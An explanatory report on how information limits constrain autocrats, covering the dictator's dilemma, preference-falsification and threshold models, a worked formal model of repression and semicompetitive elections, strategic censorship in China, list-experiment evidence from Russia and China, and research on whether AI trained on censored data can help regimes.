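# How Capable AI Changes the Information Limits on Autocratic Power

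## What does an autocrat need to know, and why is it hard to find out?

An autocracy is a political system in which citizens cannot remove the ruler through free and fair elections. Autocrats usually punish their opponents. People who expect punishment keep their opinions to themselves, so the ruler knows less about his own country. Political scientists have long treated this loss of information as a limit on how repressive an autocracy can be and how long it can last. Their usual example is the last speech of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania.

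On 21 December 1989 Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in central Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara, where security forces had fired on protesters. The regime had bused in workers and military units and told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to Making the History of 1989's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*. The Caravan puts the crowd at more than a hundred thousand, most of them workers who had no choice about coming. Ceauşescu had some reason to expect cheers, because tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same square in August 1968 when he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*). This time people jeered. State television was broadcasting live, and the pictures show him confused, then arguing with hecklers, until a guard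 hurried him inside. He and his wife Elena fled Bucharest the next day as the army began to side with the demonstrators. Their captors tried and executed them on 25 December, according to EBSCO's *Ceauşescu Is Overthrown in Romania*.

We can only guess at Ceauşescu's beliefs that morning from his face on a video. He certainly knew of some discontent, since miners had protested in 1977 and factory workers in 1987, and Timişoara had been in revolt for days. But he seems to have misjudged how many of the people in front of him, who had applauded on cue for years, were also discontented.

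### What a ruler needs to know

*Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) estimates that nearly half of the world's population lives under some form of non-democratic rule. The rulers of these countries have two basic ways to stay in power. Repression means punishing or threatening people to stop them from opposing the ruler. Co-optation means giving people jobs, money, services or a share of power in return for their support or silence. Rulers use both to prevent popular revolts and removal by insiders such as generals, ministers or party rivals. To use either one well, a ruler needs to know what citizens want, what his own officials are doing, and who could act together against him. Other people hold most of that information and have reasons to keep it from him.

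A citizen who dislikes the government gains almost nothing by telling it so, and may lose a job or go to prison. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, this is why some autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up systems for petitions. If a published poll showed that 70 percent of people opposed the ruler, those people would learn how many others agreed with them. The ruler wants to know what people think without letting them learn it about one another, but most honest ways of asking reveal it to the public too. Egorov and Sonin list several uses that dictators have for elections, including gathering information, disciplining officials and projecting strength, but they don't list giving voters a chance to replace the ruler.

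Autocrats face what economists call the principal-agent problem with their officials, in which a superior depends on subordinates who have their own interests and know things the superior does not. A provincial governor whose promotion depends on the harvest may also be the one who reports the harvest. Farrell expects officials to doctor numbers that shape their careers. Democracies have this problem too, but there an opposition party, a newspaper or a court can expose the governor. An autocrat has usually shut down or tamed all of these. Egorov and Sonin find that ministries, advisory committees and intelligence services mostly fail to fill the gap in autocracies, and that rulers often structure them in ways that keep information from flowing. Rulers do this even though they need to know what their subjects need, partly because an able subordinate is also a more dangerous one. They therefore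 tend to surround themselves with people who are loyal and not very competent.

Conspirators have the most obvious reason to hide what they know. They are often frustrated minorities within the ruling class, as Farrell notes, so they know how the regime watches people. Bystanders also have reasons to hide what they know. A colonel who hears of a plot has to guess whether it will succeed before deciding whether to report it. The security service that would investigate has the weapons and files to carry out its own plot.

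Mass revolt is also hard to predict, because the people who will take part may not know it yet. What each of them does depends on what the others do.

### Why a regime can look stable until it falls

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this point and published it some months before Ceauşescu fell. Its central idea is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, because honesty is risky. A person who falsifies a preference joins the applause rather than just keeping quiet.

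*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) models how citizens choose whether to publicly back the government or the opposition. Each citizen weighs reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments for being known as a supporter of one side, against integrity, the discomfort of professing something one does not believe. Citizens ignore whether their choice will change the regime, since one person's influence is too small to matter. Because the rewards and punishments grow with the number of people on each side, each citizen has a switching point, the size the opposition must appear to reach before they will back it. Someone who detests the government will switch when the opposition still looks small, while a mildly dissatisfied neighbour waits until joining is nearly safe.

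The sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier shown in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on these switching points, which he called thresholds. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, and so on up to a person with a threshold of 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. An observer who interviewed both crowds beforehand would have found them practically identical.

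A crowd that is more discontented on average can even be less likely to act. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Everyone is eager to act, and the average threshold is far below the 49.5 of Granovetter's first crowd, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

Kuran's model gives a similar result for a whole society. The table below shows three of his worked cases. The percentages weight people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. The last column is Kuran's measure of "revolutionary potential", which is the size of the swing a revolution would bring minus the size of the push needed to start it, each as a share of the largest possible swing.

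| Society | Public opposition today | Expected opposition needed to start a cascade | Public opposition after a cascade | Revolutionary potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | No cascade possible | – | 0 |
| B | 0% | More than 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| C | 0% | More than 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

A ruler who can see only public behaviour cannot tell these societies apart, because in all three everybody publicly supports him. In society C, the government would fall if an event convinced people that a quarter of their fellow citizens opposed it. The angriest would switch sides first, which would make it safer for the less angry to follow, and so on until nobody supported the ruler.

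A ruler who could read private opinion would be much better off, since he could begin to tell C from A, but he would still not know when to expect trouble. In Kuran's model, rising discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. People's expectations of one another also have to shift, or the rewards for siding with the government have to fall relative to those for joining the opposition. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Kuran gave the example of the Tunisian uprising that opened the Arab Spring. It began when a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, but tens of other people had done the same without any such effect.

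The theory has a lot of historical evidence, mostly cases in which revolutions took people by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. In May 1978 the Empress was asking who Ayatollah Khomeini was. Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, told close associates that spring that the Shah would probably survive. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that people of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Kuran's own paper accidentally provides another example, citing an observation that hopelessly inefficient regimes, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely while their elites stay united, about three years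 before Albania's Communists lost power.

Surprise alone, though, can't show whether millions of people had been hiding a long-standing hatred of the regime or many of them changed their minds quickly, and nobody had measured private opinion in Iran or Russia beforehand. Granovetter's model is also too rigid, because each person joins at exactly a fixed number of participants and never otherwise. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people err occasionally, most of the sensitivity to a single missing person disappeared, because sooner or later somebody else would join by mistake. Crowds that had seemed stuck without an instigator could also start on their own. So the claim that one person's presence or absence decides the outcome is probably too strong for real crowds. Public calm is still a poor measure of private consent, which matters more to a ruler.

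### The dictator's dilemma

The ruler partly controls preference falsification, because it depends on how harshly he punishes honesty. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the resulting problem, known as the dictator's dilemma, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Threats make people afraid to criticise the ruler. The more they fear him, the less he knows about what they think, and the less sure he can be that he is safe. Wintrobe concluded that the stronger the ruler, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

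Co-optation does not solve the autocrat's information problem, because people paid to be loyal have as much reason to pretend as people who are frightened. The chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (online edition, 2012) uses the Roman emperor Nero as its example. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did and often entered musical contests as emperor, but he could not use force or money to find out whether he played well.

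In practice, the dilemma is a choice between two possible mistakes. When crowds are cheering, the ruler can call out the security forces anyway, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or he can trust the cheering and risk being wrong, as Ceauşescu was. Gehlbach and colleagues add that his opponents usually don't know how widespread discontent is either. They cite research on East Germany, where people commonly understood the extent of discontent only after the public had turned out to protest. Although the ruler's own ignorance endangers him, his opponents' ignorance of their numbers helps keep him in office. Wintrobe's argument also doesn't imply that a repressive ruler is worse off on balance, since secret police also break up revolts. In Gehlbach and colleagues' formal model, the outcome depends on how repressive the regime is.

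### What "capable AI" means

All this reasoning dates from a time when rulers could learn what people thought only by having other people ask them, overhear them or read their letters. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would change that. He wrote that the urge to concentrate all information in one place, the great handicap of twentieth-century autocracies, "may become their decisive advantage" in the twenty-first. Farrell, with the political scientists Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that officials would go on doctoring the data and that a system trained on bad data gives bad answers. Farrell later described these as claims about what was plausible, a description that fits both sides' arguments.

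The answer may depend on the kind of AI. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort new items into categories. It can match a face in a camera image to a name, or flag a post that a censor would want to remove. Farrell describes one, from a Chinese social media company, that scores posts for political sensitivity. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that can read, write and reason in language after being trained on very large amounts of text. A classifier can label a petition, while an LLM can work out what the petitioner is complaining about and compare it with what the local governor reported. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on an LLM, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It could request the governor's records, notice that some are missing and look for them elsewhere.

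Classifiers are the oldest of these technologies, and autocracies were using them well before LLMs became common. By December 2026 the strongest LLMs, working as agents alone or in large teams, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best models that anyone could download and run on their own computers were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest models.

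## Does repression leave a ruler less informed and less secure?

Most scholars of autocracy take it almost for granted that repression leaves a ruler less informed. Wintrobe's claim that it also leaves him less safe is less obvious, because the secret police who frighten people into cheering also break up revolts. It is hard to tell by argument alone which effect is larger, so Gehlbach and colleagues built a small mathematical model, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025.

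### A ruler, an opposition and a cheering crowd

The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and holding power is worth 1 to either of them. Neither player knows whether the ruler is popular with ordinary citizens, but both start from the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is. In a repressive country the opposition can't trust opinion polls either, or even private conversations with old friends.

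The game then runs in three steps:

1. Both players see a public signal, such as a rally, that looks either supportive or hostile. A popular ruler always gets apparent support. An unpopular ruler gets it with probability q, because frightened citizens falsify their preferences.
2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise the security forces. If he does, he is certain to stay in power, but mobilising costs him 1 − π, so he ends up with a payoff of π instead of 1.
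3. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him, which costs it k. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

Both q and π are higher in more repressive regimes. An unpopular ruler is more likely to hear cheering there. Mobilising is also easier, because the security forces are already on the payroll and the ruler doesn't have to send conscripts whose loyalty he doubts.

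A hostile signal is easy to deal with. Only unpopular rulers get one, so everyone knows the ruler is unpopular. He mobilises, and the opposition stays at home.

Repression makes apparent support harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler is popular with probability p = 0.4 and that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler with probability q = 0.45. Crowds always cheer popular rulers. In 100 such countries, 40 popular rulers and 27 of the 60 unpopular ones hear cheering. A ruler who hears cheering therefore has a 40/67 chance of being popular, or about 0.597. The general formula is p / (p + (1 − p)q). As q approaches 1, the result falls to p, and when q = 1 the ruler learns nothing from cheering.

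If a ruler has heard cheering and has not mobilised, an opposition challenge succeeds with probability 0.403. The opposition will challenge, because any probability above 0.3 makes a challenge worthwhile. The ruler can foresee this but still does not mobilise. Mobilising would give him a certain payoff of 0.45, while doing nothing gives him 0.597 on average, even though he then survives only if he is truly popular. All 27 rulers who fall this way could have saved themselves by mobilising.

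The table shows what happens after apparent support at three levels of repression. Across the levels, p and k stay the same, and q equals π for simplicity.

| q and π | Chance the ruler is popular | What the ruler does | What the opposition does | Chance he falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.769 | Does not mobilise | Does not challenge | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.597 | Does not mobilise | Challenges | 0.403 |
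| 0.70 | 0.488 | Mobilises | Does not challenge | 0 |

Under light repression, cheering is believable enough to deter the opposition. This holds while the chance that the ruler is popular is at least 1 − k, which here means until q reaches about 0.29. Under heavy repression, hardly anyone believes the cheering, but mobilising is so easy that the ruler does it every time. He starts doing so once π exceeds the chance that he is popular, at a q of about 0.55. In between, the ruler gambles that the cheering is real, while the opposition gambles that it isn't. This middle range exists only if the ruler was initially not very likely to be popular (here, p below about 0.62). With a higher p, the regime goes straight from being safe without mobilising to mobilising every time as repression increases.

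In this model, a more repressive ruler always knows less about his popularity, but he is in danger only at middle levels of repression. The ruler in the last row knows the least of the three and cannot fall, but he gives up 0.30 for that safety every time, whether or not he needed to.

### Why the opposition's beliefs matter

The ruler in the first row of the table doesn't know whether he is popular either, since even after the cheering there is a 23 percent chance that he isn't. He is safe because the opposition doesn't know, and a 23 percent chance of winning is too low to justify a challenge. The ruler in the second row is in danger because the opposition no longer believes the crowd. If challenging him cost the opposition 0.45 instead of 0.3, perhaps because the police had made it harder to organise, he would be safe without having learned anything about his subjects. Gehlbach and colleagues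 conclude that the dilemma is largely a problem of what the opposition believes.

I would not lean on the exact results, because the model is generous to repressive rulers in one important way: mobilising never fails.

Ceauşescu's own army changed sides, so the model probably overstates how safe the most repressive rulers are. *[Replication] Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* re-derives all the formal results and finds them correct, but notes that nobody has measured the model's quantities for any real regime. The worked numbers can therefore show the direction of an effect, but not its size in China or Russia.

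### Two ways to add AI

The two cases below are this report's own extension of the model. According to the replication, the ruler already receives a private signal of variable quality in the published article's online appendix. The case of better information makes that signal perfect and applies it to the numbers above.

Suppose an AI system tells a ruler, with certainty, whether he is popular, and the opposition knows he has it but can't see the answer. (Whether AI could read opinion this well is a separate question.) The ruler could still fall, because he would not always mobilise his troops when he was unpopular. If unpopular rulers always mobilised, the opposition would infer that any ruler who left his troops in barracks was popular, and would never challenge him. An unpopular ruler could then save money by leaving his troops there too. If unpopular rulers never mobilised, the opposition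 would challenge every time, and those rulers would be better off mobilising.

The only stable result is for both sides to act unpredictably. After apparent support, an unpopular ruler bluffs by not mobilising with probability 0.635, and the opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler with probability 0.55. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. A bluffing ruler survives 45 percent of the time, which is worth exactly as much to him as mobilising. Of the 27 unpopular rulers who see apparent support, about 17 bluff, so 30 percent of the 57 unmobilised rulers the opposition faces are unpopular. The opposition therefore has a 30 percent chance of winning a challenge, which exactly offsets the 0.3 it gives up by challenging.

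The chance that a ruler falls after apparent support is now 0.403 × 0.635 × 0.55, or about 0.14, down from 0.403. He could remove the remaining risk by mobilising whenever the system indicated that he was unpopular, but he sometimes chooses not to, to save the expense. If he kept the system secret, the opposition would keep challenging every ruler who had not mobilised. He would then mobilise whenever he was unpopular, and would never fall.

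Suppose instead that the ruler has no AI reading, but AI makes mobilising easier, so that π rises from 0.45 to 0.65 while q stays at 0.45. Mobilising gives him 0.65, which is more than the 0.597 he can expect from trusting the crowd. He therefore mobilises whatever the crowd does, and the opposition never challenges him. He can survive without knowing any better than before whether anyone likes him.

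Information would still help this ruler, because he could leave his troops in their barracks when he was popular. The perfect reading would raise his average payoff after apparent support from 0.65 to about 0.86. But he would also start bluffing, and would fall about 9 percent of the time. When repression is this cheap, better information saves him money but makes him a little less safe.

Changing π without changing q departs from the original model, where repressiveness drives both. The replication argues that this link is a substantive assumption, and that it fits regimes where one agency both watches and represses people, as Russia's FSB does. The result also holds if the link is kept. If easier repression also frightened more people into cheering, q would rise, the cheering would be even weaker evidence, and the ruler would have more reason to mobilise.

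AI could therefore weaken the dictator's dilemma either by revealing what frightened people think or by making that knowledge unnecessary. The second would still be possible even if AI couldn't do the first.

Ruling without information has drawbacks that the model leaves out. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model to show that preventing protests, for example by blocking off public spaces, makes them less predictable. A ruler who always mobilises his forces may therefore be vulnerable if they ever become less reliable. The economy may also suffer. In simulations by Gomes (2026), deeply autocratic regimes could prosper alongside fast progress in AI as long as their digital surveillance worked well. Where the government could not extract useful data, deeper autocracy went with falling output.

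### Elections that the ruler can lose

Autocrats had ways of easing the dilemma long before AI. One is the semicompetitive election, in which some real opponents may stand but the ruler controls the conditions. Gehlbach and colleagues add such an election to their model. The ruler decides in advance how honest it will be, for example by choosing which opponents may run or which cities observers may visit. The opposition then sees the result and decides whether to challenge him.

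The best election for the ruler is one he always wins when he is popular and sometimes wins by fraud when he isn't. He can't cheat every time, because then winning wouldn't show that he was popular. In the example with q and π at 0.45, an unpopular ruler can steal the election with probability 0.635. When the opposition sees him win, it puts the chance that he is popular at 70 percent, just enough to deter it from challenging him. If he loses, he falls from power, as Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile did after losing votes they had organised themselves. Holding such an election cuts the chance that a ruler falls after apparent support from 0.403 to about 0.15.

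A harsher regime needs more honest elections to convince people that its ruler is popular, because they discount every other sign of support. Beyond some level of repression, the ruler does better to mobilise instead, which fits how rare honest elections appear to be in the most repressive countries. Ceauşescu's Romania held elections with only "national front" candidates on the ballot, so a victory could not have persuaded anyone that he was popular.

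Elections can make a ruler more or less repressive, depending on how much repression he is capable of. Suppose he can choose how repressive to be, but can't push q and π above 0.6. Without elections he does best to stop at about 0.29, just before the opposition stops believing the crowd. With elections he does best at 0.5, because a convincing victory makes up for crowds the opposition no longer believes. In the published abstract, Gehlbach and colleagues call it paradoxical that a non-repressive way of managing information can allow more repression. But if the ruler could reach 0.71, he would go that far without elections and still stop at 0.5 with them, so elections would reduce repression.

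All this assumes that a ruler who commits to a partly honest election can stick to it when the votes come in. Egorov and Sonin warn that models of this kind can overstate a dictator's ability to keep such commitments.

In the model, the opposition learns from the election. In real elections, so does the ruler, who may know the true count even if he announces a false one. Egorov and Sonin's survey describes several studies of this. One argues that China's central authorities learn from village elections what peasants are worried about. Another finds that autocracies spend more on education and social welfare after a bad election result, as we would expect if rulers treated votes as news about discontent. But generals and ministers can read the results too, and a result that points to a possible revolution can provoke a coup by insiders who want to act first.

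Petitions and secret polls avoid this problem because only the ruler's office sees the total. But petitioners have to give their names, so they are more likely to complain about a local official or a blocked drain than about the ruler.

### Why some dictators tolerate newspapers

A ruler also needs to know what his officials are doing. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an early version of a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, describes his choice between a secret service and a free press. It points out that a secret service can collude with the officials it is supposed to watch, and that preventing this is expensive. Newspapers are harder to draw into collusion because they collect information from many places. But everyone can read them, and citizens who learn how badly things are going may coordinate against the ruler.

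*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that whether a ruler censors the press depends on where his money comes from. A ruler with a lot of oil gets paid even if his officials are bad, so he can censor the press and remain poorly informed. A ruler without oil depends on a working economy, which needs reasonably competent and honest officials, so he has more reason to tolerate journalists who expose the bad ones.

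Their data fit this. Dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, but the relationship disappears among democracies. The early version reports the pattern both in comparisons between countries and in data that follow countries over time. The contrast with democracies helps the argument, because if oil reduced media freedom everywhere, the relationship should appear there too. Still, the data measure how free the press was, not why the ruler allowed it. Oil money also pays for police and patronage, which could let a ruler suppress newspapers even if he had no interest in what they reported about officials.

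In *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen (2009) models how a ruler might get most of the benefit of a free press without the danger. The model has a central government, many local officials and the communities they run. Some officials have a chance to be corrupt, and corruption makes their communities more likely to do badly. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly, and the government punishes the officials in charge. The discontented communities read the same reports and use them to judge how many others would join a revolt.

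The government solves this by limiting bad news. Suppose newspapers may report on up to 30 troubled towns. If 20 towns are in trouble, readers hear about all 20 and see that a revolt would be small. If 80 are in trouble, readers hear about only 30. They know that at least 30 towns are in trouble, but not whether the true number is 31 or 80. The limit has to be well below the number at which people would revolt if they knew the truth, because reaching the limit is itself bad news. Until then, every local official has to worry about exposure. But the limit also keeps the government from learning the true level of discontent exactly when discontent is high.

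Lorentzen's evidence comes from China, where journalists were doing serious investigative work even though Freedom House ranked the country 181st of 195 for press freedom in 2007. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that faulty blood collection, often with the collusion of local officials, had infected whole villages in Henan province with HIV. In 2007 a television journalist exposed brick kilns in Shanxi that had effectively enslaved as many as a thousand people. The unwritten rule was "swat flies but don't beat tigers", meaning reporters could go after low-level officials but not national leaders.

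The Central Propaganda Department often let reporters work on a scandal for a while and then told them to stop, as it did with the kilns and with the schools that collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Producers of an investigative programme on state television reportedly had instructions to keep negative stories below a certain percentage. This looks a lot like a limit on the total amount of bad news, not just a list of forbidden subjects. Alternatively, brave journalists may have been publishing what they could before the censors caught up. Lorentzen doubts this, because the department could fire journalists without formal justification, so a loophole would not have protected them. But I don't think the interviews and cases settle the question, because they don't show that the limit rose and fell with discontent across the country.

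The published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), adds that more information the government doesn't control, such as news on the internet, can lead a regime to reduce media freedom. This is probably because people who already get bad news online need fewer newspaper stories to start thinking a revolt could succeed, so the censors have to step in earlier.

### Why some dictators tolerate protest

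Protests can also inform a ruler. Lorentzen (2013) argues in *Regularizing Rioting* that the Chinese government informally tolerated, and even encouraged, small protests about narrow economic complaints because they showed which groups were becoming dangerously discontented and which local governments were failing. Workers who risk arrest to protest unpaid wages show their anger more convincingly than workers who sign a petition. The government can then pay the workers, or punish their local officials, before the workers find allies elsewhere.

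In Lorentzen's model, protests are most common when discontent is moderate. Contented people have little to protest about, and when discontent is very high, a protest the regime tolerates could spread. A rise in protests is therefore poor evidence that a regime is about to fall, although observers often read it that way.

Chinese internet censorship once seemed to follow much the same rule. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, and checked which ones disappeared. The censors often left up criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people act together. Officials could therefore keep reading complaints while making it harder for the people complaining to organise.

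### What AI would do to these small freedoms

If rulers tolerate newspapers and protests because they need the information, citizens could lose both when a better source becomes available. Lorentzen's 2009 model does not include AI, but it predicts that a watchdog press becomes more attractive to a government when its other ways of monitoring officials get worse. By the same logic, an AI system that audited local governments well would make the press less attractive. In the model, officials behave because the centre punishes them, and the public reading the story is only a drawback for the government. A private audit would deter officials just as well without revealing to anyone else how many towns were in trouble.

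The argument about oil supports the same conclusion. A ruler without oil has had to monitor his officials through either spies, who may collude with them, or journalists, who also inform the public. AI that reported only to him would let him censor as freely as an oil-rich ruler while still monitoring his officials. But people would have to run the system, and they could collude with officials as spies do. Egorov and Sonin class digital surveillance with secret services, and note that a ruler who relies on secret services in effect shares power and money with them.

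Elections may be harder to replace because part of their value is in persuading the opposition, which a private AI reading doesn't do. In the worked example with q and π at 0.45, the ruler's average payoff after apparent support is 0.78 with the perfect reading and 0.85 with the semicompetitive election. The election loses this advantage when the burden of repression is low enough. At π = 0.65, the perfect reading gives the ruler a slightly higher payoff than the election, and both give a much higher payoff than mobilising every time.

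China has already reduced some of these freedoms. Cai and Chen (2022) argue that the central government under Xi Jinping has put social control first, which signals to local governments that it will tolerate their use of coercion, and that large-scale collective action has become uncommon. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes a clampdown on economic journalism, which once had some leeway, including arrests of people who reported bad economic news. The timing fits the idea that a government with better surveillance needs journalists and protesters less, but it fits several other explanations equally well. Cai and Chen point to the leadership's priorities, and Lorentzen's extension about the internet would predict a tighter press even if the government's own monitoring had not improved. The 2020 and 2022 accounts both predate the wide use of LLMs, so the changes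 they describe were not caused by AI that can read a petition and check it against a governor's report.

Newspapers, protests and partly honest elections are crude sources of information, but they don't depend on the people who run a ruler's surveillance system. A ruler who gave them up and relied on AI would have few other ways of noticing if the AI's picture of the country was wrong.

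## Can AI tell a ruler what citizens are afraid to say?

How much an AI system could reveal depends on how much people hide. Pollsters in autocracies have the same trouble measuring this as rulers do, because a stranger who asks about the president might work for the police. They can still run surveys, even in China, where the Communist Party has let scholars survey political attitudes since the 1980s. An article in China Leadership Monitor describes this permission as surprising and even perplexing.

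### How much people hide

Researchers use list experiments to get more honest answers. They randomly split respondents into two groups, then show one group three items and the other the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report how many items they agree with, but not which ones, so hardly anyone has to reveal a view on the sensitive item. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

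*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind from January 2015. Russians said how many politicians on a list they supported. The average was 1.11 for a list of three politicians and 1.92 when the list also included Vladimir Putin. The difference of 0.81 suggests that 81 percent supported Putin. When pollsters asked directly, 86 percent said they did, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

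The extra privacy makes the results much less precise. With about 1,600 respondents, the margin of error was roughly 10 percentage points either way for the list and less than 2 for the direct question. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so getting the list's margin down to 2 points would take about 40,000 people.

In China, most list experiments find clearly less support for the government than people express when asked directly. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects the main estimates. An early study by Wenfang Tang found a difference of only 4 points. Later ones put trust in national leaders at 62 percent (Li, Shi and Zhu), confidence in the national government at 66 percent (Robinson and Tannenberg) and support for Xi Jinping at 65 to 70 percent (Carter, Carter and Schick). In that last study, about 94 percent said they supported Xi when asked directly.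 The difference was even larger for fear of protesting. Only 8 percent of those who said they would not protest gave fear as their reason, while the list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40 percent of all respondents from protesting.

These are still majorities in support of the government. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also concludes that most Chinese people trust the central government, even though some overstate their trust.

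Later results from Russia cast doubt on how much of such gaps is due to fear. When Frye and colleagues repeated their experiment, Putin seemed to have far less support in the list responses than in direct answers. But they also ran placebo experiments, which used the same method to ask about people Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

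| Survey | Person | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2022, list of politicians | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022, list of politicians | Castro | 54% | 40% |
| June 2022, list of statements | Putin | 84% | 55% |
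| June 2022, list of statements | Castro | 54% | 23% |

Artificial deflation is a likelier explanation for the rows for Putin than a sharp rise in fear among Russians after 2015. People tend to undercount the items on a list, and they undercount more when the list is longer. Reading the Putin rows as evidence of fear would also imply that Russians were afraid to admit disliking Castro. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some preference falsification.

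Undercounting in list experiments can also hide discontent. In early 2021, just after the state arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, about 20 percent of Russians said they supported him, and the list experiments gave roughly the same figure. If the lists undercounted Navalny's supporters as they did Brezhnev's, his real support was higher than either figure.

The Chinese estimates need the same check. Carter, Carter and Schick used lists of statements, and their gap of nearly 30 points for Xi is about as large as the gap the same method produced for Castro in Russia. Some of the apparent hidden discontent in China may therefore come from respondents undercounting the statements they agree with. But people who suspect that the police can read an online survey may give safe answers on a list too, which would put true support even lower than the estimate. Preference falsification in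 China is probably substantial, but nobody knows its size to within 10 or even 20 points.

A ruler can use list experiments, without any AI, to get a rough estimate of what citizens think on average. To improve on that, an AI system would have to do at least one of three things: recognise forbidden speech when someone posts it, measure average opinion more accurately, or predict what people would do in a crisis, which a ruler needs to know to stay in power. Arguments about AI and autocracy often confuse these tasks. The best-known experiment on AI and repression tests only the first, which is the censor's task.

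### An experiment with a real censorship model

Political scientist Eddie Yang argues that autocracies have an "authoritarian data problem," in which repression removes honest speech from the data a regime uses to train its AI. Yang tested this on Chinese censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which circulated as a draft in 2023 and appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2026.

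According to Farrell's description of the draft, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. Yang then tested how well AI could identify sensitive posts and found that accuracy fell as prior censorship and repression rose. The drop was larger in times of crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to the draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Training on more Chinese posts made almost no difference, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

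More of the same data would not help. Suppose, for example, that one post in a hundred would attack a lockdown if people spoke freely, and fear cuts this to one in ten thousand. A million posts would give a classifier 100 examples to learn from instead of 10,000. Ten million posts would contain 1,000, but these would still come from the few people bold or careless enough to write them, and the classifier would mostly learn how those people complain. In a crisis, other people start complaining too, in words missing from the training data, though Chinese speakers on Twitter have already used some of them.

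Chinese censors faced a crisis like this in February 2020, when COVID-19 killed Li Wenliang, a doctor whom the police had threatened for warning about the new virus. As grief and anger spread across social media, the censors felt they were losing control, according to The Japan Times (2020), and officials warned of an "unprecedented challenge". This fits Yang's account, although the number of posts might have overwhelmed the censors even if their software had understood every one.

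Yang's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether a censor in a crisis would miss one extra sensitive post in a hundred or one in three. The company's model also scored posts by what the company considered politically sensitive. A platform that fears fines may delete harmless jokes and still overlook a complaint that could start protests.

### Borrowing data from free countries

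The Twitter result means an autocracy can partly correct its data with speech from places it does not control. Yang and Margaret Roberts described the wider pattern in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a 2023 article in the Journal of Democracy. Autocracies collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies get data that repression has distorted. Yang and Roberts judged that this gives autocracies the advantage.

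Tainted data had already affected a simpler technology, word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and collective action to very different adjectives. A program built on the Baidu version would inherit its associations even if nobody told it to favour the government. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million for Chinese-language Wikipedia.

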